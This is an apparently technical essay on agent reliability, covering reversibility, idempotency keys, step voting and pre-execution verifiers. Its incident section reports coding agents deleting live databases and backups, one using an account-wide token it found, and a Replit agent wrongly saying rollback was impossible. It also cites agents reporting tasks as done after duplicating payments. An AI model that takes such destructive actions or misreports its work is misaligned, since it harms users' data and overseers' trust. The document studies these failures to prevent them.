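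*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. A step with a dependable exact inverse scores 1, and a compensable step loses points for whatever the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence scores as low as its worst step, so if a booking scores 0.7 and every other step scores 1, the sequence scores 0.7. Adding an irreversible step would lower that to 0. People set these scores by hand, so they are judgements rather than measurements. *POLAR* gives every external side effect a score of 0, presumably including the email that Zhai and colleagues call compensable. Both views are defensible, because the value of a correction depends on what the recipient did before it arrived.

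### Preparation and timing

The scheme in *POLAR* also allows for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. Such actions are common. Many email services, for example, hold a message for a few seconds, during which the sender can cancel it. After that, the sender can only send a follow-up.

Deleted files can be restored if a backup survives. A law professor recovered his syllabus and a year of lecture notes from Dropbox after Claude deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose coding agent deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. He used version control, which keeps earlier versions of files and normally makes deletions easy to reverse, but the agent had destroyed the stored versions as well.

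In April 2026, a deletion that looked permanent turned out to be reversible. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the agent tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. The agent assumed the volume belonged only to a test environment, but it held the company's live database. In nine seconds, a single command removed the database and the backups stored with it.

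In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the entire account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and had no undo.

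PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Crane announced its recovery on 27 April. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Railway restored the data within an hour of its chief executive stepping in. It has since extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface.

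Even the provider had trouble telling whether the deletion could be reversed. Another customer had deleted a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were permanent. Restoring the database also did not recover the time Crane's customers had already spent doing emergency work by hand.

Agents can misjudge reversibility too. After an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, it told the user that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Incidents like this show that an agent's own opinion is a poor guide to whether an action is reversible, though they don't show how often agents delete data or whether the same agent would do so again on a second run.

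A backup can restore lost state only if it survives the command that destroyed the original. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by a developer who writes as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code ran a command in February 2026 that removed his whole infrastructure, including 2.5 years of course submissions and the automatic backups. Amazon's support team found a copy that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. He now keeps backups that the same command cannot delete, and loads one into a new database every night to check that it works.

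### Outputs that have left the system

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. A computer that saves checkpoints can restart from the latest one after a crash, but restarting does not undo its effects on the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. If the cash machine dispenses $100, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal, its records will show the $100 still in the account even though the customer has the cash.

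Before a system releases an output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. The system must also save its inputs, because the outside world may not send them again.

One classical solution is to log every event that the program's own state does not determine, such as an incoming message. After a crash, the program restarts from its checkpoint and processes the logged events again in the same order. Everything between those events is deterministic, so the program returns to its pre-crash state, including its record of what it had already sent.

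Restarting an agent from an earlier checkpoint is risky because the randomness that makes its failures inconsistent can also make its language model choose differently the second time. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a bank payment and then returns to an earlier checkpoint. The model writes a new reference number for the same payment, and the bank accepts it as a new transaction. Saving the model's choices and replaying them, instead of sampling again, would avoid the duplicate payment.

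Even a perfect solution to the output commit problem would not detect an agent's mistaken outputs. Elnozahy and colleagues consider failures in which a program stops, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier keeps running, and its log will record and reproduce the wrong payment. Logging keeps the system's records in agreement with the world, but someone still has to notice that the payment was a mistake.

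### A lost acknowledgement

Sometimes an agent cannot even tell whether its action took effect. Suppose it has to pay an invoice for $400:

1. The agent sends the payment request to the bank.
2. The bank transfers the $400.
3. The connection fails before the bank's confirmation reaches the agent.
4. The agent sees only that the request timed out.

The agent would have seen the same thing if the request had never arrived, or if the bank had not processed it yet. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this a verification gap. The table shows how many times the bank pays under each response.

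| What really happened | Retry at once | Give up | Check the account, and retry if no payment shows | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request was lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The bank paid, but the confirmation was lost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The request is delayed, and the bank pays later | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request. The bank carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely retry until it gets a confirmation.

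Without a key, checking before resending solves the first two cases. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that it cannot solve the third unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent always gets the invoice paid within an hour when its first request is lost. It must then send a second request within that hour. If the first request is instead delayed by two hours, the agent sees the same thing during the first hour as it would if the request had been lost. It therefore sends a second request, and the bank eventually pays both.

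Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for payments, email and other work. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, because they nearly always checked before retrying, but in 56% when the request was delayed. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before retrying a delayed request, the action happened twice. Nearly all of those agents had checked a record that lagged behind events.

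These failures are also hard to notice and mostly consistent across runs. Across the whole study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. When Li reran 868 of the test cases, the two runs agreed in 96% of cases on whether a duplicate occurred. A majority vote over several runs would therefore correct few of these errors, even if every run could start afresh.

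Idempotency keys were more reliable than waiting, and much faster. In one test, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Agents that had to wait up to an hour before checking got the action done exactly once in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. With keys available, they got it done exactly once in 92% of runs and took about one minute. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% for the four models in that experiment. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it for the second.

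Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found no detectable benefit from keys in a pilot with one model and 17 cases, because the model made up a new key for the same operation. The pilot is too small to outweigh Li's results, but *ACRFence* describes the same behaviour after a restart. The results probably differ because Li's agents could still read the first key in their history, whereas an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint cannot. It is safer for the software around the model to create the key and store it outside the agent's context.

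If a service does not accept idempotency keys, the surrounding software can still check whether the first attempt took effect before allowing a retry. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a wrapper that did this reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

An agent's attempt to recover from an error can do harm without duplicating an action. Trofimov and Novikov also examined recorded runs of ten models on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and confirmed 145 cases in which a block of the agent's code had failed after some of its actions had taken effect. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an action. In the rest, which an idempotency key would not prevent, the agent deleted user data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product.

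### How much of an agent's work can be reset

In much digital work, state can be reset, so Hägele and colleagues are too pessimistic when they object to ensembling for agents on the grounds that it typically cannot. A programming agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer that its operator can discard, while version control keeps a copy of the code elsewhere. A database agent can make its changes on a test copy first. The operator can discard the work and start again until someone publishes the result.

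The objection is much stronger where an agent deals with other people. A refund returns a customer's money but not the overdraft fee that the wrong charge caused. Deleting a message does not make its reader forget a secret it disclosed. People also react to what an agent does, by cancelling an order or changing their plans, and restoring a checkpoint does not reverse those decisions. An agent that controls a machine can also make irreversible physical changes, such as cutting a piece of metal.

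Many tasks combine steps that can be reset with steps that cannot. An agent may spend an hour writing and testing a program, which its operator can have it repeat, and then release the program to customers with one command. The operator could compare several runs of the writing and testing, provided that only one run goes on to the release.

Developers have little guidance on which state can be restored and which cannot. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory, others compensate for half-finished tasks, and the rarest kind undoes effects outside the system. The figure is a rough estimate for one research field and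 excludes commercial products. But the team searched specifically for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to have found so few because it overlooked the topic.

Systems that delay or undo effects exist, but they are not standard in the software developers use to build agents. *ACRFence* reviewed 12 such frameworks and found none that ensures an action takes effect exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding an agent does not undo what the agent has done outside the framework.

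## Voting on each step before it is carried out

A language model can propose an action without carrying it out. When an agent has to choose its next step, the software around it can ask the model for twenty proposals and carry out only the most common one. Proposals don't change files or move money, so the model can make all twenty from the same state without a reset.

Voting on each step applies ensembling to single steps instead of whole runs. If three of five proposed refunds have the right amount, the agent issues a single refund for that amount.

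An agent can also choose between proposals without counting votes. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a method for coding agents whose environment cannot be saved and restored. The agent samples several actions, a trained model estimates how well the run would go after each, and the agent executes only the one with the highest estimate. The real outcomes of the other actions remain unknown.

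### A million steps without an error

The best-known demonstration of step voting is MAKER, a system tested on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of the moves right would, on average, fail after about 100 moves.

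MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model must return the next move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the model has no long record of past mistakes to imitate.

The system then samples answers for that move until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, take the worst case, in which the model gives the right answer with probability p and always the same wrong answer otherwise. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The chance of choosing the right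 answer is therefore

p_sub = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance that every vote comes out right is p_sub^s. The table gives examples for a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a million correct steps | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
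| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so it allows a task 99 times as long. The lead needed for a success rate t is

k_min = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉

which grows only with the logarithm of s. The average number of calls per step is about k/(2p − 1), and the cost of the whole task is therefore of the order of s ln s.

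The formulas also show why the steps have to be small. If the system voted on blocks of m steps, a vote would count only if the model got the whole block right or made one particular mistake in it. The computation needed would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99 and blocks of 500 steps, the million-step task would take more than 100 times as much computation as with single steps. Voting on whole runs is the extreme case, with m equal to s.

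MAKER also discards suspicious answers before counting them. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model that makes an early mistake may then produce a long, confused answer. In one sample, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves when the instructions said there would be one, and kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand of the shorter ones. The system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled again.

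For the full puzzle, the team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, because more advanced models cost more and made about as many mistakes per move. With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This fits the formula, which gives a 99.9% chance of success when the model errs on one move in a thousand and the winning answer must lead by three votes. Meyerson and colleagues report one full run, which is too few to tell how often the system would succeed.

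Most moves needed only three votes, but one took 18 rounds. On that move, the model often read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten smaller disks lay on top of disk 14. In its wrong answers, the model gave the same move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways. MAKER only counts exact matches, so it split the votes for this one mistake between two candidates.

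Three features of the experiment made voting easy. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so the software could compare answers exactly. Nothing irreversible happened, because the disks existed only as text. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan.

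A smaller experiment relaxed the first condition by having the model, again gpt-4.1-mini, break multiplication problems into parts itself. Other calls voted on how to divide each problem and how to combine the results. As k rose, accuracy reached 100% on problems with five-digit numbers and 95% on those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can work without a supplied plan, although arithmetic still has exact answers and no side effects.

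### When the most common answer is wrong

According to the formula, voting makes the right answer less likely when p is below one half. Suppose that on one hard step the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes then picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten only 2%. Voting also turns variance into bias, which makes failures harder to fix by retrying. A single fresh attempt at the step has a 40% chance of being right, but with a lead of ten, almost every repeat of the vote gives the same wrong answer.

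Voting selects the right answer if it is the most common one. If voters chose the right answer 40% of the time and the other 60% were spread evenly over six different wrong answers, the right one would usually still win. However, mistakes with a common cause tend to be similar, which concentrates the wrong votes on one answer.

Average accuracy does not reveal such steps. Suppose two models both get 99% of steps right. The first has a 1% chance of error on every step. The second is always right on 59 steps out of 60, but right only 40% of the time on the other one. With k = 4, the first would almost certainly complete a 600-step task. The second would have about a 16% chance of choosing correctly on each of the ten hard steps, so it would almost never finish.

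Errors can therefore be correlated even though the votes at each step are sampled independently. Wrong votes are more common on hard steps, so a step with one wrong vote is more likely to get another. Two votes on the same step would both be wrong about once in 10,000 steps with the first model and 60 times in 10,000 with the second.

Meyerson and colleagues checked whether separate attempts tend to fail on the same moves. In a preliminary test of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong in both of two attempts. In the full puzzle, which has about 100 times as many moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The excess was greatest when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers, and smaller when it discarded them. Discarding them hardly changed average accuracy, so the main benefit was fewer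 shared errors.

Discarding long or malformed answers does not remove wrong answers that are short and correctly formatted. Voting also cannot help much when the model's history biases every sample toward the same error, as probably happened in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task.

### Looking a few steps ahead

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found hard steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of n red pieces faces a row of n blue ones on a narrow board with a single empty cell, and the two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces of each colour need only 195. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt supplied the strategy and each call to the model handled one move.

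In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those few, it usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly, for example by leaving out one piece from a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent this, but they did not test it.

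The remedy has two stages. The model first makes several independent predictions for the next move, usually as many as there are pieces of one colour. If they all agree, the system accepts the move. If they do not, the model writes out the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before it. The system rejects any sequence that contradicts the moves it has already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for its prediction of the move being decided, and the system keeps sampling until one prediction leads by three votes.

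Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard at the beginning of an answer may be easy in the middle of one. GPT-5.2 got one move right 50% of the time when it started from the current position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Different text leads the same model to make different errors.

The table shows the share of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle. "Voting" is MAKER's rule with k = 3, except that it doesn't discard suspicious answers.

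| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | Voting | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
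| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces, never with 15, and almost every time with 16. The outcome depends on whether the puzzle contains a move on which the model's most common answer is wrong, not on length alone. Each figure comes from repeated runs of the same puzzle, so a success rate of zero also shows that the failures are consistent.

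Look-ahead uses many more tokens than voting. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, it used about 7 million per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for a single answer per move. Unanimous predictions also don't reliably show that a move is easy. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer 17 times so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-stage predictions to 70. Look-ahead then used 21 times as many tokens as voting.

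Both the problem and the remedy depend on the puzzle. An agent working with real software can read the new state from a tool after each action, so it wouldn't fail by miscounting pieces in its own notes. Look-ahead, however, requires the model to predict the results of its actions. That is possible on a board with fixed rules, but much harder when the next state depends on a website or another person's reply.

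### Asking different models

If one model is consistently wrong on a step, another might not be. Pushkin and Abbé compared where several models made mistakes with 13 pieces and found that the hard moves largely differed between models. A vote among models might therefore get these moves right, though they did not test this.

In N-version programming, an older technique based on a similar idea, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the results. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200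 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a common teacher could not explain the shared failures. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

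Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and that a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. A vote of all 27 would have been right every time, since at least 19 were right in every case. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper had warned against concluding that N-version programming does not work, and said that its result might not extend to other programs.

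Writing a program several times was expensive, so the method was rarely used outside safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Whether those versions fail independently depends on the models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They compared every pair among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and every pair among 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. The rate was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%.

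Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, using a different measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Part of this may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would often agree on them. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. The figures are still relevant to voting, because an agent's task can also contain a tempting wrong choice. But the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and they answered questions instead of taking actions. The results show that a vote among different models is less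 reliable than it would be if their errors were independent, but they don't show how much less reliable it is for an agent.

The findings on puzzles and on leaderboards may both be right. Losing count in a row of identical pieces is a slip that depends on the details of a particular model, while a wrong belief about the world may come from texts that every model trained on. Mixing models should therefore help more with miscounting than with wrong beliefs.

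### Using more than the count

A vote ignores the reasons behind each answer. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the reasoning of several agents into a tree, find the points where it divides, and have another model compare the evidence for each branch. In four systems of cooperating agents, this raised average accuracy by about three percentage points over a majority vote. Asking a model to judge the complete answers did no better than voting in three of the four. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, comparing branches recovered the right answer 65% of the time. The test used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on questions, so it does not show how much an agent's results vary between runs.

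The constraints between parts of a task also provide information. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, accept that majority voting works well when independent agents look for a single answer and each does better than chance. But a proof or program consists of many smaller claims, and one test often covers several of them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik treat such a task like an error-correcting code, in which extra checks on groups of bits let a receiver fill in missing ones.

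In this model, some agents judge single claims and others check whether a group of claims holds together. Any agent may fail to answer. If a group check passes, all the claims it covers must be right. If it fails, the wrong claim can be identified only once the others are known to be right. Each claim that one check settles can help with the next, so the answers spread through the network in rounds.

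Density evolution is a method for predicting how far this goes in a very large network. The simplest case is a classical code in which each bit belongs to three checks, each check covers six bits, and a check can fill in a missing bit only if it knows the other five. If a share ε of the bits is missing at the start, the share x of messages that are still blank changes from round to round as

x(t+1) = ε · (1 − (1 − x(t))^5)²

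The receiver recovers nearly all the bits when 40% are missing, but at 45% the process stalls and about a third of the bits stay unknown. The limit is near 43% missing. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that networks of agents with more realistic checks also have such a limit, and show how to find small groups of claims that no number of rounds can settle.

The theory assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct. It covers agents that abstain and tests that time out, but the paper says it excludes confident mistakes and correlated failures. Agents make confident mistakes on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, so the theory cannot predict how a network would perform on those steps. Its practical suggestion to check several steps together is still useful, because such a check can reveal something that more votes on one step would not.

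### Step voting in agents that use tools

Outside puzzles, the gains from step voting have been much smaller. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested step voting on agents that operate a web browser, mainly with the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step the model proposed N actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and the agent carried out the most common one. The tests used two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that programs check, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on real websites, with results judged by a language model.

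| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, ten proposals per step raised success by 4.4 percentage points and used almost ten times as many tokens as a single proposal. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of votes made the agent worse. With another model, Qwen3.5-122B, five votes brought no gain on WebArena-Lite.

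Votes can be hard to count because agents may word the same action differently. An agent that finds no result may answer "N/A" or "Not found", and if the software counts these separately, a less popular action can win. Lee and colleagues had another model group equivalent actions before the count. On a third benchmark, GoBrowse, the success rate without grouping fell from 83.3% with one proposal to 80.1% with 32. With grouping, it rose to 84.5% with eight proposals but fell back to 82.1% with 16.

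The team thinks that equivalent actions with different wording also split the vote on Online-Mind2Web. The voting formula suggests a second explanation. An agent that fails three quarters of its tasks probably faces many steps where its most common proposal is wrong, and more votes make it more likely to choose that proposal. The two explanations call for different remedies, and average success rates cannot distinguish between them. The team also ran Online-Mind2Web only once per setting, so chance may account for part of the decline.

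On WebArena-Lite, all ten proposals agreed on about 40% of steps, so voting made no difference there, but they were widely spread on roughly half. Lee and colleagues therefore added an arbiter, a further call to the same model that looks at the page and picks one of the proposals. This raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but the arbiter sometimes overruled a correct majority. In an online grocery shop, for example, nine of ten proposals were to scroll down to the right category, but the arbiter clicked on a different category.

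The final method, CATTS, follows the majority when agreement is strong and calls the arbiter only when it is weak. With five proposals per step, it reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite using about four times the tokens of a single run, and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web using about five and a half times. Both scores are for the best threshold between strong and weak agreement, which the team chose on the same tasks. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite, 45.6%, is a fairer estimate of what a new user could expect, and is still 6.8 points better than a single proposal per step.

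The WebArena-Lite figures are averages over three runs. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the same task succeeded in one run and failed in another, so the study doesn't show whether step voting made the agents more consistent. This is a serious gap, since greater consistency is the main reason to expect voting to help.

Other methods also sample several actions and carry out one, but select it differently. *GTA1* (2025), an agent that operates a computer through its screen, uses a judging model to pick the action. *Bel* (2026) keeps the model's default action unless another candidate scores clearly higher, which limits the damage from a poor selection.

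*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a programming agent that samples 16 tool calls at each step and chooses among them differently when reading code than when changing it. While exploring, it prefers a call unlike those it has already made, because repeating a search finds nothing new. Once several of the sampled calls would change the code, agreement among them counts in favour of a change.

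Voting only on steps that are hard to undo could require far fewer model calls. In a run of 100 steps, three of which send a message or a payment, taking 20 proposals at every step requires 2,000 calls. Taking 20 at those three steps and one at each of the others requires 157. If errors on the three steps are random and each proposal is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would cut wrong decisions to about one in a million. CATTS decides where to use extra computation only by how much the proposals disagree, so it would give a unanimous vote to delete a database no more scrutiny than a unanimous vote to scroll down.

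## Checking an action before it takes effect

A vote compares an agent's proposals only with one another, so it misses any mistake that most of them share. Checking an action beforehand compares a proposal with something else, such as a rule, the current contents of a file or a prediction of what the action will do. The program or model that makes this comparison is a verifier. The work then runs in a loop:

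1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The verifier admits or refuses it.
3. The software carries out an admitted action, and the agent reads the result.
4. After a refusal, the agent revises the action, drops it or passes the decision to a person.

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, require the agent to obey the verdict and limit the number of retries. An agent that runs out of retries must stop and report which check it failed. They distinguish gates, which are ordinary program code, from judges, which are calls to a language model. A gate costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it can test only what a programmer has written down. In a pilot of 47 runs with a small model, gates made eight of the nine corrections. The task was answering questions, so no mistake in the pilot could do lasting damage.

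### How much a verifier reduces errors

Suppose a share e of the agent's proposals are wrong. The verifier refuses a share r of the wrong proposals (its catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). Of all proposals, it therefore admits a share e(1 − r) that are wrong and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) that are right. If the agent makes a new, independent proposal after each refusal, the error rate among executed actions is

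e′ = e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

With e = 2%, r = 90% and f = 10%, this is about 0.23%, which raises the chance of getting 500 steps in a row right from 0.004% to 32%.

False alarms barely change the error rate, but they add work. To carry out 500 actions, the agent has to make about 566 proposals. The verifier judges 90% of proposals correctly, but about 55 of the 66 it refuses are correct, because correct proposals far outnumber wrong ones.

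A check can help on steps where voting does harm. If an agent is correct only 40% of the time on such a step, the verifier above would raise the share of correct actions to 86%.

This works only if the agent sometimes proposes something better. If it proposes the same wrong action every time, e and e′ are both 1 on that step, whatever the catch rate. A verifier with a 90% chance of catching each attempt would let the wrong action through within three attempts 27% of the time. It is therefore safer to hand the decision to a person after one or two refusals than to let the agent keep trying.

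The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. A verifier built on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, is likely to share some of the agent's mistakes, and it never catches those. The table shows the chance of 500 correct steps with a verifier that catches 90% of all errors, and with one that always misses a fifth of errors and catches 90% of the rest. The last row adds another verifier with the same rates and, in the right-hand column, the same blind spots.

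| | All errors equally catchable | A fifth of errors always pass |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| One verifier | 32% | 4% |
| Two verifiers | 88% | 7% |

Once the checks mostly make the same mistakes, adding more of the same kind helps little. Checking against a different source of information, such as the account balance or the text of the file, helps more.

### Testing whether an action is well formed

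Some checks need no language model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such checks on two common actions of programming agents: running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and editing files. The checks mainly targeted silent failures, in which an action has the wrong effect but raises no error, so the agent continues as if the action had worked.

The command test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples written by people. Althoubi made the others invalid by naming a program that did not exist, breaking the syntax, or adding an option the program did not have. The verifier had the shell parse each command, looked for the program on the machine, and compared the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Each check usually took under three milliseconds.

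Checking that the command parsed and that the program could be found caught half of the errors without a false alarm. All the false alarms came from options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. When the verifier did not judge one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0%. The catch rate stayed the same, but it could not have changed because none of the artificial errors used that type of option.

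The verifier's rejections would be justified less often in daily use if fewer commands were invalid. In the test, four fifths of the commands were invalid, and 97.5% of the rejections were justified. If only 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, about 16% of rejections by the original version, which had a 10.0% false-alarm rate, would be justified. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it cannot be parsed or its program cannot be found, and issuing a warning when its options are doubtful.

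The editing test covered 640 edits to 224 Python files, each with a known correct result. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats, then slightly changed the file to simulate a change between the agent's reading and writing. Edits that referred to line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even when the file had not changed, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

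Edits that quoted the old text never caused silent damage as long as the software required a unique, exact match. If it could not find the quoted text, it rejected the edit, and an agent can recover from that by rereading the file. Accepting approximate matches let more edits succeed but put 2.3% in the wrong place, and 39% when an edit had several parts. A stricter rule, which accepted an approximate match only if it was close and clearly better than the next best, produced one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it let through only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% under the looser rule.

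The design of a tool affects how easily software can check an action. If an editing tool requires the agent to quote the sentence it wants to replace, software can check that the sentence is in the file before changing it. A request to replace line 40 gives the software no text to compare. Similarly, a payment tool could require the supplier's name as well as the account number, so that software can check that they match.

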